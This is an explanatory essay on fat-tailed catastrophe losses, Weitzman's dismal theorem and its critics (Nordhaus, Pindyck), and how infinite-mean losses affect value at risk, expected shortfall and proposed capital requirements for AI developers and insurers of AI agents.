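# Fat-tailed catastrophe losses, the dismal theorem and capital requirements for AI

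## Fat tails, missing means and the risk measures regulators use

A capital requirement obliges a firm to hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses up to a stated level. Banks and insurers operate under such rules, and a similar rule for AI developers would require them to hold capital or insurance against the harm their systems might do. To set the level, a regulator needs a number that summarizes how bad losses could be, usually some kind of average or a threshold that losses seldom cross. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published the dismal theorem, which casts doubt on the averages. He argued that when the scale of a possible catastrophe is uncertain and has no known ceiling, the expected loss to society has no finite value.

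Weitzman wrote about climate change, but the same concern now arises in AI insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that without effort to control the extremes, rare and severe events could come to dominate the expected loss, making the right amount of capital much harder to estimate. In the heaviest-tailed cases the expected loss does not exist, and it is unclear what a rule based on the average loss, or on the average of the worst losses, would then mean.

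### The Pareto distribution and its mean

The simplest distribution that can lack a mean is the Pareto distribution. Suppose every loss is at least $1 million, and count losses in millions. The chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is then

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, one loss in a hundred exceeds $10 million. With α = 1 it is one in ten, and with α = 0.5 nearly one in three. The curve has no natural scale, so a tenfold rise in x cuts the probability by the same factor whether x goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that only power laws have this property. Statisticians of extremes often report ξ, which equals 1/α, instead. Newman's exponent describes the probability density, so it equals α + 1.

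The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its exceedance curve, the plot of P(X > x) against x. Every loss exceeds any amount below 1, so that stretch of the curve contributes an area of exactly 1. The rest comes from the power law:

E[X] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−α) dx = 1 + 1/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1), for α > 1.

The mean is 2 at α = 2, 3 at α = 1.5, 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01. At α = 1, the area up to x is 1 + ln x, which grows without limit as x grows, and when α is below 1 the area grows faster. A loss therefore has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less.

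The mean is the sum of contributions from losses of different sizes. At α = 2, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $1.8 million, losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute $0.18 million, the next band contributes $0.018 million, and the total approaches $2 million. At α = 1, every band contributes the same $2.3 million, because losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the band below, so the total grows without limit. At α = 0.5, each band contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one before, so the largest conceivable losses account for nearly all of the total.

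Even a simple random variable can have an infinite mean. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give the example of 1/U, where U is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. For any x above 1, 1/U exceeds x exactly when U is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x, so 1/U follows the Pareto distribution with α = 1.

### What a missing mean looks like in data

Any real list of losses has a finite average because it contains a finite number of finite values. Newman takes up this objection using solar flares, whose sizes seem to follow a power law without a mean. He says the average of one set of flares is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to the average of the next set. Over many repetitions, most averages would be modest and a few would be enormous.

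A rough calculation shows why. The largest of n losses should lie near the level that a single loss exceeds with probability 1/n, which for the Pareto distribution is n^(1/α). With α = 2, the largest of 100 losses is around $10 million and adds about $0.1 million to the average. The largest of 10,000 losses is around $100 million but adds only $0.01 million, so the average steadies as data accumulate. With α = 0.5, the largest of 100 losses is around $10 billion and by itself lifts the average by $100 million. Among 10,000 losses the largest is around $100 trillion, and it lifts the average by $10 billion. More data push the average up instead of pinning it down. (A single loss of $100 trillion is also close to the annual output of the world economy, which is where a model without a ceiling starts to look strained.)

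Chen and Wang state the general result that, for independent losses with an infinite mean, the sample average tends to infinity as the sample grows. Monte Carlo simulation, which averages thousands of random scenarios, therefore fails too. *Fat Tails and Tail Dependence*, a one-page note, describes the same problem in historical averages, which "do not converge but whiplash".

The error is also usually an underestimate. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) considers a large but finite population whose sizes follow a power law with α below 1. The population has a true average, but a small sample usually misses the few very large values that account for most of it, so the sample average is usually well below the true one. In the paper's example, a sample of 100 from a population of a million has less than a 1% chance of an average above the true one. On this account, a firm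 or insurer with a short loss history would be more likely to hold too little capital than too much.

Record-breaking events give a cruder sign of fat tails. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, a summary from the research institute Resources for the Future, notes that Hurricane Katrina cost $91 billion, more than double the previous American record of $41.5 billion for Hurricane Andrew (both in 2011 dollars). By contrast, nobody expects the tallest person alive to be twice as tall as the second tallest. For a power law, according to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest value in a sample is typically about 2^(1/α) times the second largest, which is 1.4 times at α = 2, twice at α = 1 and four times at α = 0.5. But one ratio is weak evidence, and Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, cite normalised damage figures in which Katrina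 exceeds the next storm by only 10%.

The world contains a finite amount of money, so no loss can really have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but keep infinite-mean models because they fit many catastrophe data sets better, while results from a capped distribution can vary with the cap. Conte and Kelly similarly say that an upper bound must exist in practice, and that an estimated infinite moment means only that few or no observations lie near that bound. An infinite mean is therefore best understood as a property of the fitted model. It means that the average depends on the upper limit of losses, which the observations do not establish.

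### Two meanings of "fat-tailed"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "fat". Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that "fat tails" has no generally accepted definition, and the two in common use differ considerably.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed when its moment-generating function, the average of e^(tX) for a positive number t, is infinite. Since e^(tX) grows exponentially with X, its average can be finite only if the probabilities of large values shrink at least exponentially fast. The definition therefore covers every distribution whose tail falls more slowly than exponentially, including the Pareto and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed). His less technical paper, *Some Basic Economics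 of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), also classifies the Student-t distribution as fat-tailed, and the normal, the gamma and the uniform as thin-tailed.

Conte and Kelly use the narrower sense, in which a fat tail eventually behaves like a Pareto tail. The lognormal's tail does not, so they call it only "heavy-tailed". Nordhaus also objects that under Weitzman's wider definition, it is close to a tautology to say that fat tails produce the dismal theorem, because both require an infinite moment-generating function.

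| Distribution | Fat-tailed in Weitzman's sense | Fat-tailed in the power-law sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No | Finite |
| Lognormal | Yes | No | Finite |
| Pareto, α = 2 | Yes | Yes | Finite |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Infinite |

On either definition, most fat-tailed distributions that researchers meet in practice have a finite mean. Newman estimated exponents for twelve quantities that may follow power laws, from book sales to the populations of American cities, and nine of them have a tail index above 1. He regards some of the twelve fits as unconfirmed, and few of them concern losses. Chen and Wang note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean, and that only the fourth or fifth moment (the average of the fourth or fifth power) and those above it are infinite. For a Pareto distribution, the nth moment is infinite whenever the tail index α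 is n or less, so an index above 1 and no higher than 2 gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. Conte and Kelly cite work that puts the index for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 2, which means its variance is infinite but its mean is finite.

Infinite variance makes an insurer's job harder but not impossible. *Cost-of-capital valuation with risky assets* (2025) models an insurer whose claims average 1 in every case. Moving from lognormal to heavier-tailed Pareto claims raises the capital the insurer needs, but that capital can still be calculated at a tail index (α) of 1.1, where the standard deviation is infinite. Evidence that a loss is fat-tailed therefore doesn't establish whether its average exists, which requires an estimate of α.

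### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial regulators mostly use two risk measures. Value at risk (VaR) at confidence level p is the loss that is not exceeded with probability p, so if the 99% VaR is $10 million, one loss in a hundred is larger. Expected shortfall (ES) at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) describes VaR as the threshold of a bad day and ES as the average severity of losses on those days. International bank rules for market risk have moved from VaR to ES, and the Swiss solvency test for insurers also uses ES (*Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness*, 2025).

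Both have simple formulas for the Pareto distribution. VaR is the level v at which the chance of a larger loss equals 1 − p. Setting v^(−α) = 1 − p and solving gives

VaR = (1 − p)^(−1/α).

For ES, take only the losses above v. The chance that one of them exceeds some larger amount x is x^(−α) divided by v^(−α), or (x/v)^(−α). This is the original Pareto distribution again with its minimum moved from 1 to v, so its mean is v times the original mean:

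ES = VaR × α/(α − 1), for α > 1.

At α ≤ 1 the multiplier is infinite, and so is ES. At the 99% level, in millions of dollars:

| Tail index α | Mean loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 1 | Infinite | 100 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 10,000 | Infinite |

A regulator who required capital equal to ES could set a usable requirement for the first two rows but not for the others. Lowering the confidence level does not make ES finite. With α = 1, the 50% VaR is only $2 million, but the average of the losses above it is still infinite. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines ES only for variables with a finite mean. ES is also hard to use when α is just above 1. At α = 1.1, the 99% VaR is about $66 million and the ES about $724 million, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated tail index can be the difference between a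 large capital requirement and an infinite one.

An infinite ES is also useless for comparing risks. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) finds that the ES of a sum of Pareto losses with no mean is infinite however the losses depend on one another. A supervisor using ES therefore could not tell a firm whose disasters strike separately from one whose disasters all strike together.

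VaR always exists, as Chen and Wang stress, but it is silent about everything beyond the threshold. Take a lognormal loss whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, again in millions. Its 99% VaR is about $105 million, almost the same as for the Pareto loss with α = 1. Its ES is about $275 million, while the Pareto loss has none. A rule based on 99% VaR would treat the two firms as near equals. (Range value at risk, which averages VaR between two confidence levels and so drops the most extreme cases, is one proposed compromise.)

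The problem is sharpest when catastrophe is a rare addition to an otherwise ordinary risk. Perrier (2025) suggests modelling AI failures this way in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. Data on AI losses are scarce, so Perrier starts from a known distribution for a comparable non-AI process. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, and experts choose both ε and the heaviness of that tail. Suppose they set ε at one in a thousand and the tail index at or below 1. The mean of the whole mixture is then infinite, as it would be for any ε above zero, however mild the ordinary outcomes are. The 99% VaR barely moves, because catastrophic draws are much rarer than one in a hundred. A capital requirement based on the mean would therefore be infinite, while one based on VaR would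 hardly increase, and this gap depends on a tail index that experts chose by judgement.

VaR and ES can be far apart even when the mean loss is finite. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works through an example of AI agents in finance in which the 99% VaR is about $17,000 and the 99% ES about $166,000, a ratio of 9.8. A Pareto loss would show that ratio at a tail index near 1.1. In the example, though, the mean is finite, and the gap comes from an irreversible catastrophic action that costs roughly $80,000 each time. VaR gave a poor indication of the mean loss.

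### Expected utility and the value of an extra unit

So far the losses have been sums of money, each dollar counting the same. Economists who study catastrophes usually count a dollar as worth more to someone who has little. They assign each level of consumption C a utility U(C), a score for how well off it leaves people, and judge a risky prospect by its expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. The standard form, which Weitzman also uses, is

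U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η),

where η is risk aversion. (At η = 1 the logarithm of C takes its place.) Marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, is C^(−η), so η sets how fast that value rises as consumption falls. Let consumption today be 1 and η be 2. If consumption halves, an extra unit is worth four times as much as today, and if consumption drops to a tenth, a hundred times as much. Now suppose there is a 99% chance that future consumption stays at 1 and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.1. Average consumption falls by less than 1%, yet the expected value of an extra unit is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, about double. A drop to 0.01 with a probability of only one in a thousand would raise it to about 11.

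Utility first entered this subject as a way to deal with an infinite mean. In the St Petersburg paradox, which Chen and Wang retell, a lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff and the total is infinite. Yet few people would pay even $20 to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that players value the logarithm of the prize, which makes the lottery worth about $4 because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The same curvature gives catastrophes more weight, since each further loss of consumption reduces utility by more than the last.

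An infinite expectation can therefore arise in two ways. A money loss with α ≤ 1 has no finite mean, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. The dismal theorem concerns marginal utility, which can have an infinite expectation even though nobody can lose more than all of their consumption and the average loss is finite.

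## Weitzman's argument that uncertainty makes the expected cost of catastrophe unbounded

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1. Future consumption, C, is what people have left after climate damage and their efforts to adapt to it. He works with its natural logarithm, Y = ln C, so that equal proportional losses lower Y by equal amounts. Y = 0 means that people live as well as they do now, Y = −0.7 that consumption has halved, and Y = −4.6 that 99% of it has gone. As C approaches its minimum of zero, Y falls without limit.

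To price the uncertainty, he asks how much consumption society would give up today for one extra unit delivered for certain in the future. Marginal utility, C^(−η), is the same as exp(−ηY), so the price is

E[M] = β × E[exp(−ηY)],

where β, a number between 0 and 1, marks the future down for being far away. Other measures of cost, such as the amount people would pay to be rid of the uncertainty, give similar results in his model, though the algebra is longer.

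### When the spread is known

Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that everyone knows both. A standard formula then gives

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

This is finite for every s, because the normal tail thins out faster than marginal utility grows, but it rises steeply with s. With η = 2, μ = 0 and β = 1, the price is 1.65 at s = 0.5, 7.4 at s = 1, about 3,000 at s = 2 and about 66 million at s = 3. Economists routinely use this formula to value assets and choose discount rates, and they normally treat s as known.

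### When the spread has to be learned

Weitzman drops that last assumption. In his model, the analyst starts with a prior belief about the spread s, with probability density proportional to s^(−k). A larger k means the analyst is initially more confident that the spread is not large. Weitzman defends this form by arguing that a decision should not depend on the unit of measurement, and only a power of s has that property. The analyst then sees n independent past values of Y, which loosely represent the findings of n studies, and updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

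Each observation multiplies the density of s by 1/s and by an exponential term that approaches 1 as s grows. After n observations, the density at large s therefore falls like s^(−(n+k)). More observations make a very large spread less probable, but the density still falls only as a power of s.

The price under uncertainty is the average of the known-spread prices above, weighted by that density. Leaving out constants, the far end of the average is

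∫ exp(½η²s²) × s^(−(n+k)) ds.

This integral has no finite value for any n or k, because an exponential in s² eventually outgrows any power of s.

Weitzman reaches the same result by averaging over s first. Once s is averaged out, Y follows a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)²/(nν)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where ν is the variance of the n observations. With many observations the centre of this curve is almost indistinguishable from the normal. Far out, though, its density falls only like |y|^(−(n+k)). (The tail index is one lower than this density exponent: α = n + k − 1.) Each further fall of 1 in Y multiplies marginal utility by e^η, or 7.4 when η = 2, while the density shrinks by a factor that gets closer and closer to 1. Probability falls polynomially, marginal utility rises exponentially, and their product grows without limit.

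Weitzman credits the first example of this kind to the economist John Geweke. In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), Geweke examined constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the assumption that η is the same at every level of consumption. He found that changing the distribution or the prior information can leave expected utility without a finite value.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. Michael Schwarz proved in a 1999 Stanford dissertation that the tail of Y also follows a power law of order n + k in the general version of the model, and Weitzman's theorem relies on that proof. The result can hold even when the starting distribution is bounded. Under a uniform distribution with a known spread s, Y stays within 1.73 × s of its mean, but if s has no known upper limit, neither does the fall in Y. To prevent the divergence, the prior would have to shrink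 faster than every power of s. In the normal case, even a prior that falls exponentially does not shrink fast enough, because the price grows with the exponential of s².

### A floor under consumption

A cost-benefit analysis can't use an infinite price, so Weitzman adds a floor to the model, D, below which consumption counts as death. He ties the floor to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. Someone who would give up 1% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death values their life at 100 times their consumption, which is roughly what surveys of the evidence suggest. His parameter λ is the same rate for a society facing the end of civilization, or even of life on Earth, and he presumes it is far above 100.

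The link between λ and D is simple when η = 2. Give death a utility of zero, so that U = 1/D − 1/C for any C above the floor. At today's consumption, marginal utility is 1, and λ equals utility divided by marginal utility, or 1/D − 1. Hence

D = 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 100 the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and with λ = 1,000 it is about 0.1%. A higher λ means people would give up more to avoid the end, so they must regard it as worse. In this model a worse end is equivalent to a lower level of consumption, so the floor is lower. Weitzman notes that very large values of λ are possible only if η is above 1.

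He then holds marginal utility at D^(−η) for every outcome below the floor, which makes the price finite. The dismal theorem describes what happens as λ grows and the floor sinks. For any given n and k,

E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

Invented numbers can illustrate the speed. Let η = 2, μ = 0, β = 1 and k = 1, and suppose the analyst has four observations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Y then follows a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 4. The last column below gives only part of the price, namely the chance of reaching the floor multiplied by marginal utility at the floor.

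| λ | Floor D | Chance of falling to the floor | Marginal utility at the floor | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.039% | 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.008% | 1 million | 80 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.0026% | 100 million | 2,600 |

If the analyst had known that Y was normal with a spread of exactly 0.5, the total price would have been 1.65, and the second row would have contributed less than one part in a million billion.

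Discounting does not remove the effect, because β only multiplies the price. Discounting the future a hundredfold divides the last column by 100, but lowering the floor another two steps more than makes up for that. Weitzman concludes that the discount rate, which economists have long argued over, may matter less than how bad a catastrophe could get. He also accepts that, for any fixed λ, a catastrophe far enough in the future costs almost nothing today.

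### The 83% example

In Weitzman's one worked example, λ is 1,000, a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%, η = 2 and there is no discounting. He finds that society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe.

The floor is 1/1,001, so utility at today's consumption is 1,001 − 1 = 1,000. The catastrophe brings utility to zero, so expected utility is 0.995 × 1,000 = 995. A certain level of consumption C gives the same utility when 1,001 − 1/C = 995, which means 1/C = 6 and C ≈ 0.167. Society would therefore accept a sixth of its present consumption, for certain, in place of the gamble. In general, if q is the probability of catastrophe, the share of consumption that society would pay is

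qλ/(1 + qλ).

The same 0.5% risk would justify paying 33% of consumption if λ were 100 and about 5% if λ were 10. Weitzman himself says λ can be estimated to within about a factor of ten at best. The example also has a single catastrophe with a known probability rather than a fat tail, so the large payment comes entirely from the size of λ. This is good evidence that the answer depends heavily on how society values its own survival, but it does not show how much the uncertainty about s adds.

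### Why more data do not settle the matter

With enough observations, an analyst would learn s almost exactly, and the Student-t curve would approach the true distribution. Weitzman shows that if λ is held constant, so that the floor is fixed, the price E[M | λ] also converges to its true value as n goes to infinity.

But the number of observations needed depends on λ. However large n is, a large enough λ will push the price above any given figure. The convergence is therefore pointwise, meaning that it holds at each value of λ separately. Uniform convergence would require a single n that was large enough for every λ, and no such n exists.

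In the illustration above, suppose the analyst has 22 observations instead of four, with the same standard deviation. At a floor of 0.001, the contribution to the price drops from 80 to about one millionth. The floor would have to be below a trillionth of today's consumption to bring the contribution back to 1. The growing part of the tail begins roughly where C falls below exp(−(n+k)/η), which is about 8% of today's consumption with four observations and about a thousandth of 1% with 22. The theorem is true in both cases, but with 22 clean observations it concerns consumption levels too low for anyone to survive.

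Weitzman would not treat 22 climate studies as 22 clean observations. The model assumes repeated draws from one unchanging distribution, but a warming planet is moving into conditions with no earlier draws, where he expects the difficulty to be much greater. He also thinks sceptics can always question where an analyst sets the floor on consumption. If the analyst stops at a 90% loss, they can ask why not 99%. That question can't be answered from the data, because they come from the middle of the distribution and the price depends on the tail.

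For the same reason he rejects the simplest reply to the theorem, that infinities have no place in economics and a sensible bound will get rid of them. He agrees that bounds are easy to impose. An analyst can cut off the distribution, choose a prior that rules out large spreads or bound the utility function from below, and he imposes a floor himself. The price then becomes finite, but its size depends on where the analyst put the bound. Capping s at 1 or at 3 might look like a technical choice. With four observations and k = 1, a spread of 3 is at most 243 times less likely than a spread of 1, and the price it implies is nearly nine million times higher. Weitzman allows one legitimate escape, which is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. (Whether a ceiling on money losses can play that role for an insurer is a separate matter.)

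Simulations can easily miss rare outcomes that raise the price. In the third row of the table, outcomes at the floor have a probability of 8 in 100,000 and add 80 to the price, but a simulation with 1,000 random draws would miss them more than nine times in ten. Weitzman argues that climate simulations should sample the worst outcomes far more often than their probabilities warrant and then reweight them, and should include losses of 99% of consumption or more. When he wrote, he knew of no climate model that did so.

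### The climate probabilities he used

The theorem holds for any n and k, but its practical importance depends on how likely extreme outcomes are. Weitzman began with 22 peer-reviewed studies of climate sensitivity cited in the 2007 report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Giving each study equal weight, he put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5%, and above 10°C at about 1%.

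Weitzman then widened the measure of climate sensitivity to include the carbon dioxide and methane that warming may release from thawing permafrost and other natural stores, which the usual definition leaves out. Sensitivity equals 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. He took from earlier research an estimate that the releases would add 0.067 to g. This makes little difference when g is low, but a sensitivity of 7°C already implies a g of about 0.83, and raising it to 0.895 gives 11.5°C. The same addition turns 10°C into 22.6°C. He rounded these results down and assumed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C.

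Weitzman called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and their history bears him out. In the working paper of October 2007, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, he had used 18 studies and put the chance of more than 10°C at about 1%, and that was for a tripling of greenhouse gases. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, allowed that the 5% might really be 2% and said that the substance of his case would remain. (Climate scientists have since revised several of these inputs.)

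Weitzman defends the crudeness as part of the argument. In his model, a small and speculative probability deserves more weight the vaguer it is, because vagueness about s fattens the tail. The standard approach is to ignore such a probability until better evidence arrives. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the estimated chance of extreme warming can depend on the choice of curve. He fits a Pareto and a normal distribution to the same two facts, a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The Pareto curve gives a 1.4% chance of more than 10°C, and the normal curve gives a chance of less than one in a million. Few observations could distinguish the curves at the temperatures where data exist.

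High temperatures matter for the theorem only through their effect on consumption, and that effect is a further assumption. The 2009 model assumes that Y falls linearly with temperature, so each extra degree removes the same proportion of the remaining consumption. The damage function in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, is much milder. At 10°C it implies a loss of only 19% of output, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2% over two centuries. Weitzman finds so small a loss implausible and notes that DICE's function was never meant for such temperatures. But he concedes that fat-tailed temperatures would not make extreme climate change count for much unless damages rose far more steeply than in DICE.

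### An infinite welfare cost without an infinite loss

The theorem is about welfare, and the infinite result comes only from marginal utility. In the model's units, no outcome reduces consumption by more than 1, and in the illustration with four observations, consumption falls below today's level by less than 0.25 on average. Yet under the same distribution, if there is no minimum level of consumption, the price of an extra unit of consumption is infinite.

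An infinite welfare cost and a money loss with an infinite mean can each occur without the other. Weitzman's result needs only a power-law tail in the logarithm of consumption, whatever the tail index. In the illustration, Y has a tail index of 4, so its mean and variance are finite, and with 22 observations the index would be 22. Conversely, a firm might face claims with a tail index of 0.8, and therefore an infinite mean, that were too small relative to the world economy to change anyone's marginal utility much.

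A regulator therefore cannot cite the dismal theorem as proof that a given firm's expected shortfall is infinite, since that depends on the tail index of the firm's monetary losses. Weitzman himself says that a fat tail is much less of a concern when the risk affects only a small part of a person's or a society's assets, because exposure is then naturally limited. The theorem is relevant to capital rules mainly because some harms could exceed what a firm could pay and reduce the consumption of society as a whole.

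### Where the theorem bites

Almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster, so a theorem that applied equally to all of them would not help anyone choose between them. Weitzman proposes judging each case by the size of λ and by how much is known from prior understanding (k) and experience (n). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when k + n is high, because the tail is then thin enough. When k + n is low and the damage has no evident limit, he would put the burden of proof on any analyst who leaves the tail out.

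Asteroids are his example of high n. Astronomers know a good deal about orbits and about how often large objects have struck the Earth, so the probability of a collision is small and almost known. He estimates that a climate cataclysm within two centuries, at 1%, is roughly 10,000 times more likely than an impact of the size that occurs once in a hundred million years. (Simple division gives 5,000, which is well within the accuracy of the 1%.)

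Genetically modified crops are his example of high k. People had little long-term experience with them in 2009, but he saw a general reason to doubt that their genes would overrun wild plants. Natural selection has acted on countless combinations of genes over millions of years, and plants with traits that farmers want are unlikely to outcompete the survivors in the wild. He argues that climate change is different because no past injection of greenhouse gases was as large and fast, and no known principle sets a comfortable upper limit on the climate's response.

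The test's weakness is that k and n are defined exactly in the model but only loosely outside it. Weitzman doesn't give a value for either for crops, asteroids or the climate, and he admits that his ranking of the threats may be "little more than raw intuition". Someone who distrusted the argument from natural selection could move modified crops from high k to low k, and nothing in the model would settle the dispute.

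Weitzman lists other threats whose worst cases might be comparable to that of climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He says each may deserve its own analysis under the theorem, but he doubts that any is as critical as climate change. He does not analyze runaway computer systems. By his test, the case for including them would depend on how short their record is and whether any known principle limits the damage they could do.

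## The reply that the infinity comes from the utility function

Weitzman's infinite price depends on two assumptions, that the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail and that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Many of his critics challenged the second. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he set out in a 2010 draft.

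### When the tail decides the answer

Nordhaus sorts problems by how much extreme outcomes affect the decision. Under tail irrelevance, they make little or no difference. Under weak tail dominance, they matter a good deal, but the answer converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, the answer never converges, so there is no best policy.

His example is a building code for an earthquake zone. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of striking in a given year, and decide that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% a year. In many cases the distance would hardly change, because rarer earthquakes are more destructive, but not enough to offset their rarity. Under strong tail dominance, the distance would grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000,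 and continue without limit. The dismal theorem is a case of strong tail dominance.

To show when this happens, Nordhaus keeps Weitzman's utility function, with η above 1, but replaces the learning model with a simple assumption about the worst outcomes. Near zero, the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. (This k is unrelated to the k in Weitzman's prior.) Utility is proportional to −c^(1−η) and marginal utility is c^(−η). Multiplying each by the density gives terms proportional to c^(k+1−η) and c^(k−η). The area under a power of c, measured down to zero, is finite only if the power is above −1. Hence

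expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − η > 0,

expected marginal utility is finite only if k + 1 − η > 0.

If k = 2 and η = 2.5, the two expressions equal 1.5 and 0.5, so both expectations are finite. If consumption always lies between 0 and today's level of 1, expected marginal utility is 6. Outcomes below 1% of today's consumption have a probability of one in a million but contribute a tenth of that total (0.6). This is weak tail dominance, because very unlikely outcomes contribute a large share of a finite total.

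With k = 1 and η = 3.5, the expressions equal −0.5 and −1.5, and both expectations are infinite. An analyst who ignored outcomes below 10% of today's consumption would estimate expected marginal utility at about 41. Lowering the cutoff to 1% raises the estimate to about 1,300, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to about 42,000.

When η lies between k + 1 and k + 2, expected marginal utility is infinite but expected utility is finite. An extra unit of consumption then has an infinite price, yet society would give up only a limited share of its consumption to eliminate the whole risk.

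Nordhaus concludes that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high. But his example has a thinner tail than Weitzman's. He partly acknowledges this when he notes that his example concerns the level of consumption and Weitzman's concerns its logarithm. At k = 2, each tenfold drop in consumption cuts the probability a thousandfold. In the earlier example with four observations, dropping from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption cut the probability only about fivefold, and the next tenfold drop cut it threefold. With a tail like that, expected marginal utility is infinite for any η above zero. Nordhaus has therefore shown that the theorem depends on which quantity has the power-law tail, but he has not found an error in it.

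He also doubts that Weitzman's tail describes what scientists believe. Most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics, he argues, and there is little reason to force it into a model in which people learn only by sampling. (His other complaints are that the theorem contains no policy choice and that past climates and economic collapses point to a thinner tail.)

### The asteroid objection

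Nordhaus makes his main objection to the utility function itself with the example of an asteroid that has a minute chance of hitting the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. With η above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption falls to zero, so society should pay the $10 trillion whether the probability is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but finitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. A society with those preferences would accept a tiny risk of ruin if removing it were extremely expensive.

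The objection succeeds against the utility function with no floor, but Weitzman's version has a floor, which makes the payment finite. A society with a $100 trillion economy and λ = 1,000 would, by the formula from his 83% example, qλ/(1 + qλ), pay more than $10 trillion only if the probability q were above about one in 9,000. At a probability of 10^(−10) it would pay about $10 million. Weitzman can therefore avoid the absurd conclusion, but only by choosing a value for λ.

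### What a cap on marginal utility does

Pindyck (2010, journal version 2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps marginal utility and examines how much of the theorem still holds. He argues that infinite marginal utility makes no sense, even when consumption is so low that people die. He suggests a limit based on the value of a statistical life, or on a large multiple of it if future generations would be lost too.

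In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so 10°C of warming destroys 91% of it. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, a thin-tailed exponential with a mean of 2°C and a fat-tailed Pareto with a tail index of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. Both give about a 10% chance of reaching 4.5°C, but the chance of reaching 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto.

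Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then holds marginal utility constant above some temperature T*. With his numbers, the expected values are

exponential: 13 − (4T* + 12) × e^(−T*/2)

Pareto: 3 × (1 + T*)^(2/3) − 2.

| Warming at the cap, T* | Consumption left | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
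| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99°C | 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 999°C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 0% | 13 | Infinite |

(The two highest temperatures are physically absurd. They are there to match floors of 1% and 0.1% of today's consumption.)
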